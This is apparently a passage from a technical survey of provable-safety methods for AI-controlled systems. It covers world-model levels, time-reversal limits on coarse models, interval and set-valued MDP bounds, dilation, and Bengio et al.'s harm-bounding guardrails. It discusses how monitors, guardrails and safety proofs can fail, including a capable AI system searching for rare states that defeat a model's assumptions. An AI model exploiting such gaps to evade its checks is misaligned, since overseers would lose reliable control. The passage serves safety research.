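| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have written |
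| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None. The safety specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is the strictest, but few useful claims about a tank can reach it, because there are possible worlds in which water boils at 40 degrees. Level 4 is therefore usually the highest level that a proof about physical harm can reach. One system can use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

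The case for level 4 starts from the argument by Dalrymple and colleagues that the best current theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains. Physicists have no settled theory of quantum gravity, for example, but its effects appear irrelevant to present AI systems. A proof based on current theories would then be trustworthy, provided the specification also required the system to stay within the domains where they are accurate.

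They concede that the "immense computational complexity" of producing and verifying such models is a main challenge. They propose working in stages, as science does when it treats a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles. Containment carries over from stage to stage, so each proof would only have to connect two neighbouring descriptions. But few of these connections have proved error bounds so far. Engineers, for example, usually measure the strength of steel rather than derive it from the behaviour of electrons.

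According to a footnote in the same paper, even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, which nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Researchers have to infer such facts from data, so a level 4 model would still have an empirical part that the proof assumes.

### The reversed gas

A proof that covers every fine state also faces an obstacle that physicists have long known about. Suppose a partition holds a gas in the left half of a box. Once someone removes the partition, the gas spreads evenly through the whole box. In 1876, as *History and outlook of statistical physics* recounts, Josef Loschmidt pointed out that reversing every molecule's velocity would make the gas retrace its path and gather in the left half again.

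*A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) sets out the argument. The laws of classical mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so if a system can go from state x to state y, it can also go from y with all velocities reversed to x with all velocities reversed. The reversal leaves the entropy unchanged. It also leaves every molecule where it was, so a coarse model that records only density, temperature and pressure can't distinguish the reversed gas from an ordinary one.

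The same argument applies to the tank. Suppose a tank at 95 degrees cools to 60 in a sealed room with the heater off. If every molecule in the tank and the room then reversed its velocity, the tank would heat back up to 95 degrees. The reversed state starts at 60 degrees, so it belongs to the 60-degree cell. A coarse model that satisfies containment must therefore allow a tank at 60 degrees to overheat with probability 1, even with the heater off, so its upper bound on overheating is vacuous.

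In classical mechanics, each fine state of an isolated system has only one possible future, so its probability of entering a given cell is either 0 or 1. A single fine state that leads to harm therefore raises its cell's upper probability of harm to 1. Dividing cells into smaller ones rarely helps. *The Fate of Causal Structure under Time Reversal* (2022) describes the abnormal microstates (fine states) as distributed throughout each coarse state, so splitting a cell by temperature is likely to leave some in every part.

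This problem did not arise for the tank in the earlier bounds calculation because its rule included a random disturbance with a known distribution. The disturbance stood for everything the model left out, so the model already included an assumption about how probable the fine states were.

### How rare are the exceptions?

Classical mechanics preserves volume in the space of all positions and velocities. The arrangements that will gather in the left half after a given time therefore take up no more volume than the left-half arrangements they turn into, which is at most 1/2ᴺ of the total for N molecules. This limit is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100 molecules, and for a litre of air it is a decimal with more than 7 × 10²¹ zeros after the point.

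*A selection of nonequilibrium issues* shows how strong this effect is in a simple reversible system. A coarse quantity m shrinks by a fixed factor at each step, say from 1 to 0.8 to 0.64. Running the dynamics backwards from a typical fine state with m = 0.64 shrinks m again, to about 0.51. Some fine states do return to 0.8, but they are exceedingly rare.

*Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* (2022) stresses that typicality, the property of holding for nearly all microstates by volume, is not a probability. To conclude that a small share of a cell's volume has a small probability, engineers have to assume something about how probability is distributed inside the cell.

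A weak assumption is enough. Let d be the share of the cell's volume that an exceptional set E occupies, and suppose the true probability density is nowhere more than K times the uniform density. Then:

P(E) = integral of the density over E ≤ K·d

If K is 1,000 and d is 10⁻¹², the exceptional set has probability at most one in a billion. For a litre of air, K could be 1 followed by a million zeros and the bound would still be negligible.

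The assumption defines a credal set of all densities up to K times uniform, so a larger K makes the set wider. If a share q of a cell's fine states leads to harm in the next step, the upper probability of harm is K·q or 1, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example, a room loses a tenth of a degree each minute while its thermostat records whole degrees, so a tenth of the fine states in the 20-degree cell leave it in the next minute. The upper probability that the recorded temperature drops in that minute is 0.2 with K = 2 and 1 with K = 10.

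### What supports the assumption?

The bound on density has to hold at every step, but the dynamics can break it. Suppose the room's temperature starts out uniformly distributed between 20 and 21 degrees, so K is 1. If the thermostat still shows 20 after nine minutes, the temperature must be in the lowest tenth of the cell. The density there is ten times uniform, and the reading is certain to drop in the next minute.

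The gas has the same problem on a much larger scale. If it starts at random in the left half of its container, its possible arrangements still occupy the same tiny volume after it has spread, so the density is roughly 2ᴺ times uniform. The exceptional set has a share of about 1/2ᴺ, and multiplying the two gives a bound of about 1, which rules nothing out. Yet gases don't gather in one half of their container. *Microscopic Reversibility and Macroscopic Behavior* describes the puzzle: a microstate that came from a lower-entropy state must be atypical in some respects, but treating it as typical still gives correct predictions of its future. Treating it as typical gives wrong answers about its past.

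One way around this is to make the assumption only once, about how the system was prepared. Engineers would then need to know the share of starting states that lead to harm at some point in the period. This approach is sound, but it loses the step-by-step calculation that makes coarse models easy to use.

Outside disturbances offer better support for the step-by-step version. *Maxwell's demon and impossibility statements* notes that real systems are not perfectly isolated, and reversed motion is so fragile that slightly nudging a few molecules can spoil the return. Disturbances also spread probability over neighbouring fine states. Suppose random draughts shift the room's temperature each minute by an amount uniformly distributed over a range half a degree wide. Whatever the temperature was before, its density is now at most twice the uniform density over a one-degree cell, so the chance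 that it lies in an exceptional set covering a share d of the cell at that minute is at most 2d. Engineers can measure draughts, so there is evidence for this kind of K.

A more fundamental explanation is the Past Hypothesis, according to which the universe began in a state of very low entropy. It helps explain why we never see reversed gases, but it can't be used to find a value of K for a chemical plant.

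The argument does not cover two kinds of hazard. The first is ordinary defects, such as a hairline crack in a steel wall. Cracked arrangements may be a tiny share of all the ways to arrange the wall's atoms, but corrosion and bad welding produce cracks all the time. No modest K holds for them, so the model has to include cracks explicitly. The second is deliberate selection. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) observes that physical processes run in their familiar direction as long as nobody interferes too meticulously. Physicists can interfere that way in special cases. Since 1950, they have used radio pulses to make the scattered spins of atomic nuclei line up again. An attacker or a capable AI system may also search for rare fine states, and a bound on density that holds under normal use can then fail.

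### When the model is wrong now and then

Where perfect containment is out of reach, engineers can fall back on the earlier guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each of n steps. With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Steps | Probability of safety is at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 0.905 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 |

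A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. To keep the guarantee at 0.9999 for that long, ε would have to be about one in ten billion.

The formula also requires the error probability at each step to be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. If engineers know only that each step, taken alone, has an error probability of at most ε, the worst case is that no two errors occur in the same run. The guarantee is then 1 − nε, which is zero after a million steps. Dependence between errors can also help. If the model is either right for the whole run or wrong throughout, the chance of any error during the run may be as low as one in a million.

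The value of ε also needs evidence. About three million independent test steps without an error would support an ε of one in a million with 95% confidence, but that evidence depends on which conditions were sampled, a dependence that proofs were supposed to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting each guarantee to a short period, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. This keeps n small for each proof, but the risks still add up across periods unless the checks between them catch some of the errors.

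### A test in changed surroundings

Engineers can also use data to look for failures of containment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) built an interval MDP from data in one simulated environment and then measured how well it fitted other environments. They assumed the controller and the laws of motion were known, so only the perception errors were uncertain.

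In the main experiment, an agent starts in the corner of a square 12 units on each side. It must come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the far walls. It has its own exact position but only noisy estimates of the target's. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 cells, collected 200 estimates in each, and turned the frequencies into intervals. At their 95% confidence setting, they proved a success probability of at least 0.69 from the corner and 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

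They then added a constant bias to the estimates and recorded 1,000 runs for each bias. For every cell, they calculated the Bayesian probability that the new distribution of errors lay inside the old intervals. An environment's overall score is the median of these probabilities across the cells.

| Environment | Bias | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (four data sets) | 0 | 1.000 | 0.65 to 0.78 |
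| Mildest of ten shifts | 2.45 | 0.505 | 0.0000 |
| Largest of ten shifts | 3.00 | 0.025 | 0.0000 |

All ten shifted environments scored 0.0000, so the method separated them perfectly from the unchanged one. However, the task was easy, because even under the mildest shift the agent failed about half the time, so counting failures would also have revealed the change. Peper and colleagues excluded biases between 0 and 2.45, the range where an early warning would be most useful, because they could not conclusively label these environments as inside or outside the model.

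The median is also a lenient score, because containment has to hold in every cell. Suppose the data cover 100 cells and half of them have a probability of 0.78 or less. If the cells are independent, the probability that all 100 fit is below 0.00001. Peper and colleagues considered using the lowest cell instead, but found that cells with few data made it too unstable. Their theorem about new environments requires the whole model to fit, so a high median does not establish the guarantee. The score is more useful for detecting a poor fit than for showing containment.

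The other experiment used a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The proved probability of reaching the top was 0.9991, but this was for starting points close to the goal with the car already moving fast. The validation data had the same level of image noise as the training data, so the experiment did not test whether the model held under other conditions.

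### The sceptics' case

Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches a complicated and partly unknown reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to study the threats directly, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Andrew Dickson makes a longer case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One of his examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain design errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

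Dickson also raises objections about scale and measurement. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while predicting what a new virus would do to a person seems to require simulating trillions of cells over years. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. When researchers at Google mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden defects or altered parts.

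The objection about measurement is weaker against imprecise models than against exact simulation. A credal set can cover many starting conditions, so nobody has to measure them all. But the set must still be narrow enough to prove something, and the virus example gives no reason to expect it would be.

### When the hardware breaks the rules

Computers seem to be the best case for containment, because engineers design them so that it holds. A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and each stage pushes the voltage back towards the middle of its range. Small physical differences inside a cell therefore disappear before they can affect the result, which is why a proof about software can usually leave out electrons.

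Rowhammer shows how the design can fail. A common type of memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, which it refreshes many times a second. In 2014, researchers reported that rapidly rereading the same row of memory could flip some bits in neighbouring rows. Security researchers soon showed that a program could use this to take control of a computer.

A typical software proof assumes that a memory location changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid, repeated reads of one row of memory flip bits in nearby rows, violates that assumption even if the proof contains no error. This access pattern rarely arises in ordinary use, so ordinary testing gave little warning, but an attacker can produce it at will. Engineers could repair the model only after somebody discovered the effect. They could then allow for flips after too many rapid reads, and prove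 that the hardware keeps the number of reads below the limit.

### Replies to the sceptics

Ammann answers both critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model. But a model can be accurate without being exact, for instance if it specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can likewise be true while leaving most of the world unspecified.

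She applies this to Dickson's virus. Researchers could check every protein that the virus codes for against every protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This would replace simulating a body, and each check would concern a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a sound model. However, the test still relies on biologists' knowledge of how viruses enter cells, and it would pass a sequence that caused harm by another route.

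Steve Omohundro, whose proposal for provably safe DNA synthesis machines both critics attack, gives a simpler answer in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine refuses to make anything else. The proof would then be about a machine that engineers can design for the purpose, and would not have to predict what a sequence does in the human body. The board could still approve a harmful sequence.

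Dalrymple and colleagues respond more generally to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This helps because other people can examine a written assumption such as "memory changes only when a program writes to it", but writing it down doesn't show that it is true. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. But an AI needs only one plan that works, and it can adjust that plan along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

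As a further safeguard, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model and hands control to a simpler backup if they disagree. In one such design, engineers need to prove only that, for the next two steps, the main controller will keep the system in a state from which the backup can recover. A commenter who attended the workshop where the guaranteed-safety paper was drafted objects that a real guarantee would make a monitor pointless. But the guarantee is conditional on the model, which the monitor checks. The commenter also calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible", a challenge that can be met only by building some.

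A monitor works best when an error shows up well before any harm. Suppose a machine's hourly probability of failure is 0.06, but the model's upper bound is 0.05. A monitor with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 4,400 machine-hours of data to have a 90% chance of detecting the error. Detection would take even longer for the tiny probabilities in typical safety limits, and the monitor would give no warning of a sudden failure that the model left out. The backup also needs its own guarantee, which may rest on the same faulty model.

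The most persuasive reply is to limit the claims to suitable systems. Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood areas that aren't dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. The commenter finds this frustrating, because advocates cite well-understood systems to argue that proofs are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do.

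ARIA's 2026 plan, which starts with cybersecurity, is consistent with this narrower aim. In some of the later physical systems, engineers would certify the controller, monitor and backup together. Ammann expects that as AI systems find more of the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit. The plan also lists Dickson's question about matching a proof to the actual machine as an open problem.

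People remain the hardest part of a system for such a model to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a set of possible behaviours, which for an operator at a control panel could include any sequence of button presses. The resulting bound is useful only if engineers have built the plant so that no such sequence can cause a rupture.

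## How much is lost to caution?

A bound that is too loose blocks systems that are in fact safe. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong, a commenter doubted that model checking could ever work for a realistic world model, because the model would have too many states and actions to check and a coarse version would lose precision. Dalrymple agreed that engineers must trade computing time against tightness. But he replied that a computer can find a sound bound for a model with infinitely many states in finite time. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence in an AI system, nobody releases the system, and the failure is "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself beyond human control.)

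He is right that rejecting a safe system doesn't release a dangerous one, but it can still do harm. Suppose a plant's present controller causes an accident with probability 3 in 10,000 a year. A new controller would cause one with probability 1 in 20,000, but engineers can prove only that the probability is at most 2 in 10,000, and the specification allows 1 in 10,000. They have to reject the new controller, so the plant keeps one that is six times as dangerous.

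More is lost to caution if other developers deploy powerful AI without any proof. In that case, a system that never passes protects nobody, and the requirement delays only the developers who accept it. Dalrymple's position is therefore strongest if everyone has to pass the same test, but ARIA now considers a timely agreement to require this less likely than it once did. Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale, but hoped that AI would help find better proofs. He thought the hard part was a language for combining world models.

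### Small risks add up

The machine from the earlier example fails with probability between 0.01 and 0.05 each hour. After 100 hours, the coarse model puts the probability that it has failed between 0.634 and 0.994, while the exact figure is 0.920 after a cool start and 0.926 after a warm one. The bounds are furthest apart at about 40 hours, when they are 0.331 and 0.871 and the exact figures are 0.630 and 0.658. The bounds are this wide because the coarse model allows the hourly risk to stay at either extreme throughout.

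For rare harms, the limit grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, as the allowance for model errors did. A limit of 10⁻⁴ over a million steps therefore requires a limit of about 10⁻¹⁰ per step. The learned robot model had a limit of about 0.001 for leaving its permitted range. If the same limit applied at every step, the limit over 1,000 steps would be 0.63.

This calculation assumes that harm is possible wherever the system is. In a model with many cells, the upper probability of harm grows only when the adversary can bring the system close to danger. If the disturbances have a maximum size and the controller keeps the tank in cells from which it cannot overheat, the upper probability stays at 0 for any number of steps. For long-running systems, it therefore helps to choose a design for which the model rules out harm.

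Letting the adversary choose again at every step inflates the risk bound most when the real unknown never changes. Suppose a tank alternates between heating and cooling, and its thermometer has a fixed error in an unknown direction. If the thermometer reads too low, each heating step has a one-in-a-million chance of overheating the tank. If it reads too high, each cooling step has the same chance of freezing it. Over 1,000 steps, the true risk is about 500 in a million whichever way the error goes. But the adversary can make the thermometer read low during heating and high during cooling, which raises the bound to twice the true risk. With ten kinds of step, each made dangerous by a different fault, the bound could be ten times too high. Modelling the unknown as one value shared by all steps removes this excess but makes exact calculation slower.

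### What intervals forget

Separate intervals also lose constraints that link several cells. An example from Gracia and Lahijanian's *Beyond Interval MDPs* has six regions in a row and a disturbance with five parts, each with probability 1/5. From region 1, the first part takes the system to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on, up to region 5 or 6 for the fifth.

No part of the disturbance is certain to end in a particular region, so every lower limit is 0. The upper limits are 1/5 for regions 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others. These intervals allow probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5 for the first three regions and 0 for the rest. But the fifth part always ends in region 5 or 6, so those two regions must together receive at least 1/5. If they were the goal, the interval model's lower bound on the probability of reaching it in one step would be 0 instead of 1/5.

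Gracia and Lahijanian compare two ways to keep this information. A multi-interval model adds limits for groups of regions, such as "5 or 6". A set-valued model records the exact probability of each part of the disturbance, together with a list of the regions it can lead to, and lets the adversary choose from each list. If harm is the concern and Vₙ(B) is the upper limit from cell B with n steps left, the worst case for one action is:

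Σ over disturbance parts c of P(c) · (largest Vₙ(B) among the cells B on the list for c)

With the set-valued model, a computer only has to search each list for its most dangerous cell, whereas the multi-interval model requires solving an optimisation problem for every cell and action. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same cells and disturbance parts, the set-valued bounds are at least as tight as the multi-interval ones, whichever groups engineers choose.

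The improvement depends on the system. Set-valued and interval models give identical limits for the heated tank, but their limits differ on the three benchmarks. Two of these are simple wheeled vehicles, described by two or three coordinates, that must reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. The third is a multi-room heating system that must keep temperatures within a safe range. The gap in the table is the difference between the upper and lower probabilities of success, averaged over starting cells. The time includes building the model and computing the bounds.

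| Test | Model | Average gap | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 dimensions, 5,626 cells | Interval | 0.048 | 19.3 | 0.58 |
| | Multi-interval | 0.023 | 68.2 | 0.86 |
| | Set-valued | 0.020 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| Vehicle, 3 dimensions, 27,001 cells | Interval | 0.497 | 13.3 | 0.55 |
| | Multi-interval | no result | over 360 | 1.87 |
| | Set-valued | 0.260 | 27.9 | 0.96 |
| Four rooms, 20,737 cells | Interval | 0.150 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
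| | Multi-interval | 0.102 | 149.5 | 0.83 |
| | Set-valued | 0.021 | 7.4 | 0.54 |

Gracia and Lahijanian wrote all the programs in MATLAB to make the times comparable, although faster specialised software exists for interval models. In three dimensions, an older kind of multi-interval model, whose groups cannot overlap, did little better than plain intervals. Its gap was 0.490.

They also simulated the vehicles to measure how often the controllers succeeded. With the coarsest division of the disturbance in three dimensions, the interval model gave an average proven success probability of only 0.05, but its controller succeeded in 87% of simulated runs. The set-valued model gave 0.41, and its controller succeeded in 91%. With the finest division, the proven figures rose to 0.48 and 0.71, while the simulated success rates hardly changed. Three of these four controllers would have failed a specification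 requiring a proven success probability of 0.70, although all four succeeded in more than 85% of simulated runs.

The set-valued model's advantage grew with dimension. Going from two rooms to four raised the interval model's gap from 0.031 to 0.150, but the set-valued model's only from 0.013 to 0.021. The set-valued model's memory use grew faster than the interval model's, from half as much to nearly three times as much, because its lists overlap more in higher dimensions. Gracia and Lahijanian chose noisy systems, which are hard to bound, but even the smallest gap in their tests, 0.013, is 130 times a limit of one in 10,000.

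### What finer cells buy

Engineers can also tighten a bound by using smaller cells. Gracia and Lahijanian increased the grid for the two-dimensional vehicle from 30 to 75 cells per side. The interval model's gap fell from 0.156 to 0.048, but the calculation took about 23 times as long and used 34 times as much memory. The set-valued model had a gap of 0.033 with only 45 cells per side and took under two minutes.

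A finer grid can also stop narrowing the gap. Going from 45 to 60 cells per side more than tripled the interval model's computing time but left its gap at 0.064. The disturbance was divided into the same 145 parts in every run. In the three-dimensional tests, Gracia and Lahijanian kept the grid fixed and divided the disturbance into 101 parts instead of 37. This reduced the interval gap from 0.885 to 0.497 and the set-valued gap from 0.558 to 0.260, while about doubling the computing time.

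Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 128 in seven. Splitting only the cells where the bounds are loose can save some of this work. But smaller cells remove only the uncertainty that comes from simplification, so engineers who don't know a drone's mass still have to weigh it.

### When an observation widens the bounds

More data can make the bounds worse. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose probability of heads, q, could be anything from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent, and an observer learns only whether the coins match. Before that, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 1/2. The coins also match with probability exactly 1/2, whatever q is. Therefore:

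P(fair coin heads, given a match) = (q/2)/(1/2) = q

P(fair coin heads, given no match) = ((1 − q)/2)/(1/2) = 1 − q

Since q is unknown, the probability of heads could now be anywhere between 0 and 1, whichever result the observer sees. In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) use the term dilation for cases like this, where every possible result of an observation gives bounds that strictly contain the original ones.

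The philosopher Roger White treats dilation as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities. The observer knows beforehand that the first coin is fair and that either report will replace 1/2 with the whole range. White finds it absurd that such a report should destroy a well-founded opinion. If the observer can foresee ending up with the whole range, it also seems they should adopt it before hearing either report.

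Another philosopher, James Joyce, accepts dilation as the correct response to the evidence. A match makes it very likely that the fair coin landed heads if the second coin nearly always lands heads, and tails if the second coin nearly always lands tails. The report is informative, but the observer doesn't know whether it favors heads or tails, and an answer of 1/2 would hide this. The mathematics supports Joyce here, because the probability would stay at 1/2 if the report were independent of the fair coin for every value of q.

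Seidenfeld and Wasserman call dilation counterintuitive, but they study it as a real consequence of using sets of probabilities, with important implications for robust statistics. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) review further examples in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*. According to Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, Walley's theory of lower previsions avoids the other updating anomalies in a recent critique but not dilation.

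Dilation can occur with an ordinary alarm. Suppose a machine has a hidden fault with probability 0.01. The alarm goes off in 1% of fault-free machines, but nobody knows how often it detects a real fault. If it sounds, the probability of a fault lies between 0 and 0.503. If it stays silent, the probability lies between 0 and 0.0101, with the upper bound reached if the alarm never detects faults. If the specification allows a fault probability of at most 0.01, the machine passes before anyone checks the alarm and fails afterwards whether or not it sounds, because both upper bounds exceed the limit.

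Engineers can avoid this by proving the limit for a complete plan, including the response to each reading. If the plan is to shut the machine down when the alarm sounds, the probability of running a faulty machine is at most 0.01, and lower if the alarm works. The infra-Bayesian update rule also keeps an agent to the plan it made beforehand. The danger is recalculating the bounds after each reading and then responding to the new worst case without considering the earlier plan.

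### Rules less strict than the worst case

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose between actions when probabilities are imprecise. Suppose a plant's operators have three plans for the night, and the probability of frost is between 0.1 and 0.7. The table gives invented figures for accidents per 10,000 nights.

| Plan | Without frost | With frost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run normally | 10 | 100 | 19 to 73 |
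| Run slowly | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Drain the pipes | 90 | 20 | 41 to 83 |

The worst-case rule picks running slowly, because its upper limit, 60 accidents, is the lowest. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rule allows any plan that is best for at least one distribution in the credal set. Running slowly fails this test, since for every probability of frost one of the other plans has at most 55 accidents. Walley's maximality rule rejects a plan only if a single alternative is better for every distribution in the set, so it permits all three plans.

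Other rules always give a ranking. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of each plan's best and worst figures. With equal weights, it favours running normally, which scores 46, over running slowly at 60 and draining the pipes at 62. Minimax regret compares each plan with the best one for the same probability of frost, and picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. It also favours running normally, which is never more than 32 accidents worse than the best plan.

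These rules can avoid needless caution, but none of them ensures that the chosen plan is safe. If the specification allows at most 65 accidents per 10,000 nights, only running slowly passes, while the Hurwicz rule and minimax regret both lead to a plan that might cause 73. In a safety case, the less strict rules are best used for choosing between plans that have already passed the worst-case test.

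### Weighing hypotheses by the evidence

Every member of a set of distributions counts as possible, even one that the data make very unlikely. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose to bound harm using only hypotheses that remain plausible. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member. Always following the most worried member would be safe but might block almost every action. Their method still follows the most worried member, but it first excludes those whose theories fit the data badly.

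The method is a guardrail that checks each action beforehand and blocks it if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The first version assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. It multiplies each theory's posterior probability (its probability given the data) by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Once there is enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a higher product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The prediction used is then at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed.

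The second version allows each observation to depend on earlier ones, as happens when an agent's own actions produce its data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose share is at least α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if:

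α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior. But the condition on α is strict. If the true theory has a prior of one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below one in 20 million. A theory with a posterior of one in 20 million could then block an action.

The theorem also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior probability, which is the realizability condition that infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid. Nobody knows this prior probability, so nobody can confirm that α is small enough. If the true theory is missing, the posterior may never settle, as Bengio and colleagues show with an example like the fair coin in an earlier version of the paper. In the later version, they suggest using whichever listed theory is closest to the truth.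 But a theory that is close because it predicts ordinary data well can still be wrong about a rare accident. One of the paper's open problems is to find bounds that need only partial theories of the world.

### An experiment with exploding levers

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a game with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden pattern. There are 1,024 possible patterns, all equally likely at the start. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but it explodes and ends early if a single reward exceeds a threshold. The agent prefers levers with high expected rewards, which are also more likely to cause an explosion.

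The results, averaged over 10,000 games, depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a Bayesian guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse.

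A 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. The guarantee is pessimistic, since at larger values of α the estimate was, on average, at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But the overestimates came mostly from safer levers. For levers with a true explosion probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

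Even a guardrail that calculated risk from the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with a risk of up to 0.1. If every action carried a risk of 0.1, the probability of an explosion within 25 turns would be 0.93.

Bengio and colleagues put overcaution first on their list of open problems. A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from a harmless action. If the guardrail always blocks the action, the agent never collects the evidence that would refute the theory. They suggest that a mentor could provide this evidence by demonstrating harmless behaviour, without letting the agent experiment.

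### Later work on cautious prediction

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of a guardrail for an AI system that only predicts. The guardrail uses the posterior probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses, instead of searching for the most worrying plausible hypothesis. This should block fewer harmless actions, but an average can hide a dangerous possibility, as it did with Ellsberg's urn.

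The guardrail compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the harm from withholding it. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Doubling a small risk adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, whether the risk starts at one in 100 or one in a million. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system gives no prediction, and a safe fallback can take over. This comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking an answer because of harm that would happen anyway, but a purely relative threshold can block answers that add only a tiny absolute risk.

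The predictor is a neural network that only approximates the posterior, so the paper adds a safety margin. If the network's error is at most 0.01 and the posterior probability of harm must stay below 0.05, the guardrail should accept only predictions below 0.04. For rare harms, such a margin can block everything. If the limit is 0.0001 and the error can be 0.001, the guardrail must reject even a prediction of zero.

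Bengio and colleagues argue that with enough training, the predictor will rarely be very confident when the posterior is not. This holds for the usual mix of questions, so the predictor may still be overconfident on unusual ones. The paper's safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor that hides harm in a coordinated way, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its guarantees are also relative to the posterior, so even a perfect predictor may assign a low probability to a hazard if the data contain no sign of it.
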